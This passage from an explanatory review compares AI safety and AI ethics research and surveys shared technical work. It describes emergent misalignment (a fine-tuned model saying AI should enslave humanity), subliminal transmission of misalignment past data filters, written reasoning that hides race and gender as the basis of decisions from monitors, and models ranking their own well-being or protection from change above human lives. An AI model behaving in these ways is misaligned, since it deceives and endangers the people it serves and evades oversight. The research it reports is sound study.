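The fields meet most directly in the last row, moral reasoning, which was a subject of about 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers but only 10% of disengaged ones. The subject can lead to cooperation, as when a researcher uses a safety method to teach a model a particular community's values, or to conflict, as when a critic doubts that anyone can turn competing values into a single training target.

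About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness, meaning how well a system copes with attacks and unusual inputs, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, found that much published safety research resembles the older safety engineering behind aircraft and nuclear power stations, and argued for a more inclusive field. The robustness figures complicate that argument, because the resemblance doesn't bring safety research any closer to ethics. An engineer who makes an image classifier less sensitive to noise may have as little contact with research on discrimination as someone who worries about superintelligence.

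Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, gives a much more critical account of the gap. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Between 2020 and 2025, safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, passing that of ethics. Direct harm to society came up in 78% of the ethics papers but only 11% of the safety papers. Just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro argue that the field's idea of safety determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias, and that this idea leaves out Black people.

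Part of this result follows from the definitions they gave the model, which had to put each paper in exactly one class. Ethics included discrimination, while safety included misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so a study of racism in chatbots would normally go under ethics even if its authors thought of it as safety research. A separate count avoids some of this problem. Of the 254 papers in any class that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety. Abstracts leave a lot out, but it is hard to explain such a low number that way.

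The two fields seem to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of papers year by year and found that the fields' papers were growing more alike, mainly because safety papers were coming to resemble ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent change by making all scientific writing sound the same.

### A fault or a division of labour

Researchers can't tell whether the gap between AI safety and AI ethics is unusual without comparing it with the gaps between other neighbouring fields. Specialists in heart disease and cancer, for example, probably don't write many papers together, and few people would call that a schism in medicine. Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made such a comparison. Both pairs measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are, but not what harm the separation does.

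There are good reasons to leave the fields apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging them, but they accept that separate communities can pursue different ideas without having to agree, and that some disagreements reflect differences in values that more discussion won't remove. They also note that staying out of the quarrel can protect a researcher's funding from politics. In the United States, where the government has turned against diversity research, a safety laboratory that merged with a fairness group might lose grants.

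A merger could also be unequal. The researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* welcomed the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the fields together, but felt that it still leaned towards safety. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought the attempts to bridge the fields hadn't quite worked that year. If the larger field sets the agenda, the smaller one might gain an audience but have less room to pursue its own questions. For example, an ethics researcher who thinks that a police force shouldn't have face recognition at all may not want to spend a career making it more reliable.

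The best argument for bridging the two fields is that one field's remedy can cause the other field's problem. Some methods for making language models less toxic have made the models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups. A safety team that tests only for toxic output would count such a method as a success. Both fields can also overlook a problem. Only six of the papers that engaged with or integrated the other field examined whether many AI systems that each seem safe alone are safe together. If hospitals, banks and employers all build on the same model, one hidden fault could cause widespread discrimination and breakdowns.

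The separation may also affect companies' rules. Silva and Oduro point out that most AI developers' safety frameworks require extra safeguards when a model becomes too capable in areas such as weapons or hacking, but set no such limit for discrimination. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. However, commercial and legal concerns also influence which dangers companies monitor, so closer contact between researchers might not change the frameworks.

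In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe three drawbacks of tying AI safety to extinction. Doing so may put off researchers who care about safe systems but don't fear extinction, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against useful safety measures. All three are plausible, but they can't be tested by a review that counts topics.

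Isolation can also let mistakes go unchallenged. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the safety community's forums and prize competitions. They described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. The paper proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would document their methods and share their materials so that outsiders could check their claims. Safety researchers could adopt such a code without collaborating with ethics researchers, though ethics researchers would be well placed to do some of the checking.

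### What keeps researchers apart

Disagreement about which dangers are serious may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers, who rated the risk of four scenarios, including biased decisions and human extinction. Technical, social and policy researchers broadly agreed about how great the risks were, and respondents rated both bias and extinction among the higher ones. But recruitment was mostly through one joint conference, whose attendees are more likely than other researchers to take both concerns seriously.

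The respondents differed more about methods. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others, and they valued studies with human participants less than social researchers did. Such studies are also expensive. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Students also depend on their supervisors, and one described slipping social questions into a doctorate that still had to look like ordinary AI research.

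Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference sessions with reviewers from both fields, and research that combines the fields' methods. They also suggest shared benchmarks that test whether a model both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats groups fairly. The benchmarks seem the most practical of the three proposals, because researchers could use them without first agreeing about extinction. They should report the two results separately, since in a combined score, strong resistance to attack could offset unfair treatment.

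## Technical methods and failures that the two concerns share

Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together, but they often study the same language models, which were trained on largely the same text. Some faults in these models concern both fields, and methods from one field can work on problems in the other.

### How bad examples spread beyond their subject

Biased training data usually makes a model worse at the task the data describe. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that bad examples can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally refuses harmful requests, by training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security weakness without mentioning it.

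Betley and colleagues released the work in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. According to the publisher's summary on Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice in response to other questions. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Because they selected the questions, 20% is not the rate a user would see in ordinary conversation.

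*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The examples also have to show an assistant deceiving someone. This makes dataset curation harder, because a filter that checked only the code would treat the harmless teaching examples and the harmful ones alike.

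The leading explanation is that a language model learns to write as many different characters, because its training text includes the words of both patient teachers and villains. Later training selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes how this explanation applies to models trained on insecure code. An assistant that secretly sabotages its user's program is probably malicious or sarcastic in general, so training on such examples favours a malicious character, and the model then writes as that character even when it answers questions about philosophy. The explanation doesn't predict how consistent the new character will be.

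There is some evidence for this inside the models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four models with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that often match recognisable ideas. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened the parts linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. When the researchers strengthened a single part in a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Weakening the same kind of part in a misaligned model brought it almost back to normal.

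Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text connected with these parts and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Bender and colleagues had blamed web text for the stereotypes in language models, so web text may contribute to both problems. The search doesn't prove that the stories caused the villainous character. Showing that would require training a model without them.

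Other researchers doubt how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning did produce misaligned models, but that the results depended heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but much of this effect came from the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that the uneven lengths were in the safe answers written for that study, not in the data behind the earlier findings. If so, the length problem undermines the claim that a cured model becomes immune to further misalignment, but not the original finding of misalignment. That seems the fairer conclusion, although the measured rates of misalignment may change a good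 deal with the choice of examples and questions.

Experiments with insecure code can't show whether unfairness spreads in the same way when a company fine-tunes a model on its past hiring decisions. But Soligo and colleagues, whose work is described in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), argue that it is easier to make a model misbehave in general than on one task alone. The company therefore has good reason to test the model on other subjects as well as on job applicants.

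### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers usually train a model on nearly everything they can collect and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. If they release the model's parameters, anyone can undo the refusals with further fine-tuning, often within several hundred adjustments to those parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start. Several of them worked at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's remit had stopped covering bias that year, but its researchers were using dataset curation, the remedy people most often propose for bias.

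The filter had two stages. A program first searched the training documents for biology terms, using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. About 92% of the training documents passed without further review. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell risky biology from ordinary biology and other text, could then check the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

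The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. These documents made up 8.4% of the main training set. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions on virology and similar subjects, as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

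The filtered models knew much less about these subjects but did as well as the unfiltered models on others. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with existing defences could withstand.

Filtering didn't help when an attacker supplied the missing information along with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning. The models were small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing biology from the data that remained.

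Limiting a model's knowledge can prevent only some kinds of harm. A model without knowledge of dangerous viruses is less useful to a terrorist, but it is no easier to switch off. Removing every mention of race from the training data would not make a model fair, and it would leave the model with less knowledge of discrimination.

### Traits that a filter can't see

A filter has to recognise the text that it should remove. Alex Cloud and colleagues found a case in which there was nothing recognisable to remove, and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design:

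1. The researchers instruct one copy of a model, the "teacher", to be obsessed with cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. They fine-tune another copy, the "student", on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers with enthusiasm for cats.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers trained students on numbers from a misaligned teacher, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Nature Asia reports that the students still produced harmful answers.

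The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are versions of the same model, which suggests that the signal isn't a message that any reader could decode. Nature Asia notes that researchers don't yet know how it works, and that most of the traits in the study were very simple, such as a favourite animal or tree. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of changing all its parameters. If that is right, developers might avoid the problem by training all the parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

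Developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. If a preference for applicants of one race could pass through such text, an auditor might read every line and find nothing wrong. Experiments with cats and trees don't show that a racial preference can pass this way, but they do give developers a reason to record which model produced their training data. Gebru's datasheets would be a natural place for that record.

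### Training on human feedback

Nobody can write a formula for a polite or honest answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a company pays people to make many such comparisons and trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

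P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If people choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, A's score should be about 0.85 higher than B's. The company then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues developed a way to train a model on people's choices between pairs of its behaviours, for goals that people can recognise but can't specify. They used about 900 of these comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, with comparisons from about 40 contractors. The new model followed instructions better and, when told to be respectful, produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it was not significantly better on two standard tests of social bias.

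Training on human feedback can make a language model's prejudice harder to find. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English without mentioning the writers' race. The models associated the writers with less prestigious jobs. Training on human feedback had improved what models said openly about Black people but had not removed this hidden prejudice, so the gap between their open statements and their hidden prejudice had widened.

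The method also raises the question of whose preferences count. Suppose that 70% of the people making comparisons prefer one answer to a religious question and 30% prefer another. The first answer will get the higher score, and a model trained only to maximise the score will give it every time. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this effect without removing it. Disagreement is common. OpenAI's contractors, for example, agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

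Current models seem to have unusually uniform values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with people from many countries. The people fall into five broad groups, from the curious to those who respect authority, and countries differ mainly in how many people belong to each. The models cluster tightly at the edge of the human range, and their values vary less than those of any human population in the comparison. Human feedback may be part of the cause, but the models also learned from overlapping collections of text.

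### Editing race and gender inside a model

An employer's simplest defence against bias is to tell a model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks found in their hiring study that such instructions worked in simple tests but often failed in realistic ones. For the model Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White candidates' interview rates rose from 2% to 11% despite the same instructions.

The researchers then tried a method from *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. As a model processes a résumé, it turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations separately for examples with White-associated and Black-associated details, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, u, along which the model's activations vary with race. They found a direction for gender the same way. Safety researchers have used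 nearly the same subtraction to find a direction for malice, by comparing a model's activations after "evil" and "kind" instructions.

To remove the influence of race, they replaced each activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction (u has length 1), and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If those averages were 1 and 3, b would be 2. The edit would move every résumé to 2 on this scale and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

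In the four open models that they edited, the gaps fell to under 1% in most tests and stayed below 2.5% in all. The edit also worked on résumés that mentioned a historically Black college but had no name suggesting race. The side effects were modest. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and the average acceptance rate in tests without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

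This is the clearest case of a safety method helping people whom AI might treat unfairly, but it has limits. The study covered only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and its prompts usually lacked detailed job descriptions. An employer that rents a model over the internet can't edit its activations. The edit also leaves the rest of the résumé unchanged, so a candidate who never had the chance to get good experience still looks less experienced.

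The study also gave safety researchers evidence about the limits of monitoring software like OpenAI's, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which a change of race or gender reversed the decision of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more trustworthy for hard problems, where a model needs the intermediate steps, than for a decision it can easily justify afterwards. A monitor that catches an agent planning a break-in could therefore miss bias in a model that screens résumés.

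### Unequal values for human lives

Some safety researchers treat unequal regard for people as a form of misalignment. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) required 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another. They then tried to predict the choices by assigning each outcome a single number, called its *utility*. This worked better for larger models.

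For lives and other things that can be counted, they fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

N is the number of lives, and a and b can differ between countries. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. They also implied that GPT-4o's own well-being had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American.

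Mazeika and colleagues accept that one could call this training-data bias, and suspect that large models have similar utilities because they share training text. They consider it more serious than an ordinary bias because the choices form a consistent system that a model might act on. In their tests, the largest models picked the highest-utility outcome in more than 60% of open-ended questions.

Critics have shown that measurements of models' preferences depend heavily on which answers the question allows. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o could answer "no preference" when comparing lives in 11 countries. It did so for every pair, but when the researchers removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared again. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studied 24 models, found that they gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of questions about their preferences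 when the format allowed it.

Small changes in wording can change the rates considerably. When one person reran the experiment with a reminder that the people in the rejected option would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The formula helps explain why. If a is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of b gives a rate of ten to one, because ln(10) is about 2.3. Halving the gap reduces the rate to about three to one.

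Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the choices inside ordinary writing tasks, such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Across five models and more than 1.2 million choices, some of them about countries' qualities, the broad order of outcomes hardly changed. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of the seven world regions tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to the AI itself above preventing one death in that region when the task was a school essay, but it did not do so for any region when the task was a news article.

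Models may not act on such rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices that had not been used to fit them, but the paper also reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. The ten-to-one figure is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person.

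A neutral answer isn't good evidence of fairness either. The models in Karvonen and Marks's study looked fair in simple tests but favoured some candidates in realistic ones. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) found a small but consistent lean towards women in seven models (52% to 55%, where 50% would be an even split). Auditors will learn more by testing the decisions people actually want a model to make than by asking it what a life is worth.

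As a remedy, Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, a group chosen to represent the public. They report that this reduced political bias, including on questions outside the training set. The simulation used American census data, so no real citizens took part, and it left out people outside the United States, whose lives the model had also been comparing.

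### Where the overlap ends

A fairness test only compares how a model treats different groups, so the fine-tuned GPT-4o could pass one even though it planned to enslave humanity, because the plan applied to people regardless of race or sex. Karvonen and Marks's edit would make a model fairer to job applicants, but they didn't design it to stop an agent from cheating on a test or breaking into a server, and they didn't check whether it would.

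People can also fully control a system and use it to discriminate. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the tutoring company iTutorGroup set its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software turned away more than 200 qualified applicants, and in 2023 the company paid $365,000 to settle the case. A more capable model that always obeyed would make such orders easier to carry out. Training it to refuse them would make it slightly less obedient.

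Removing harmful text can make a dataset less representative. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a collection of web pages that Google had cleaned for training language models. One cleaning step removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. They estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in English associated with Hispanic writers, but only about 6% in White American English. A model trained on the remaining pages would have fewer offensive passages to learn from, but also fewer examples of the way many Black and Hispanic people write.

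Google filtered its data to remove offensive pages, not to prevent a catastrophe, so this case doesn't prove that work on extinction risk makes models less fair. But the strictest filter in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* also removed documents by keyword. A list of biology terms is less likely to remove a disproportionate amount of text in one dialect, though it might remove more of the health information that matters in countries with many infectious diseases. The paper's tests of general ability might not reveal a loss that mainly affected one group. Developers could look for such a loss before training by counting how much text the filter removes from each dialect or region, and could use a second check, like the paper's classifier, to restore harmless documents.
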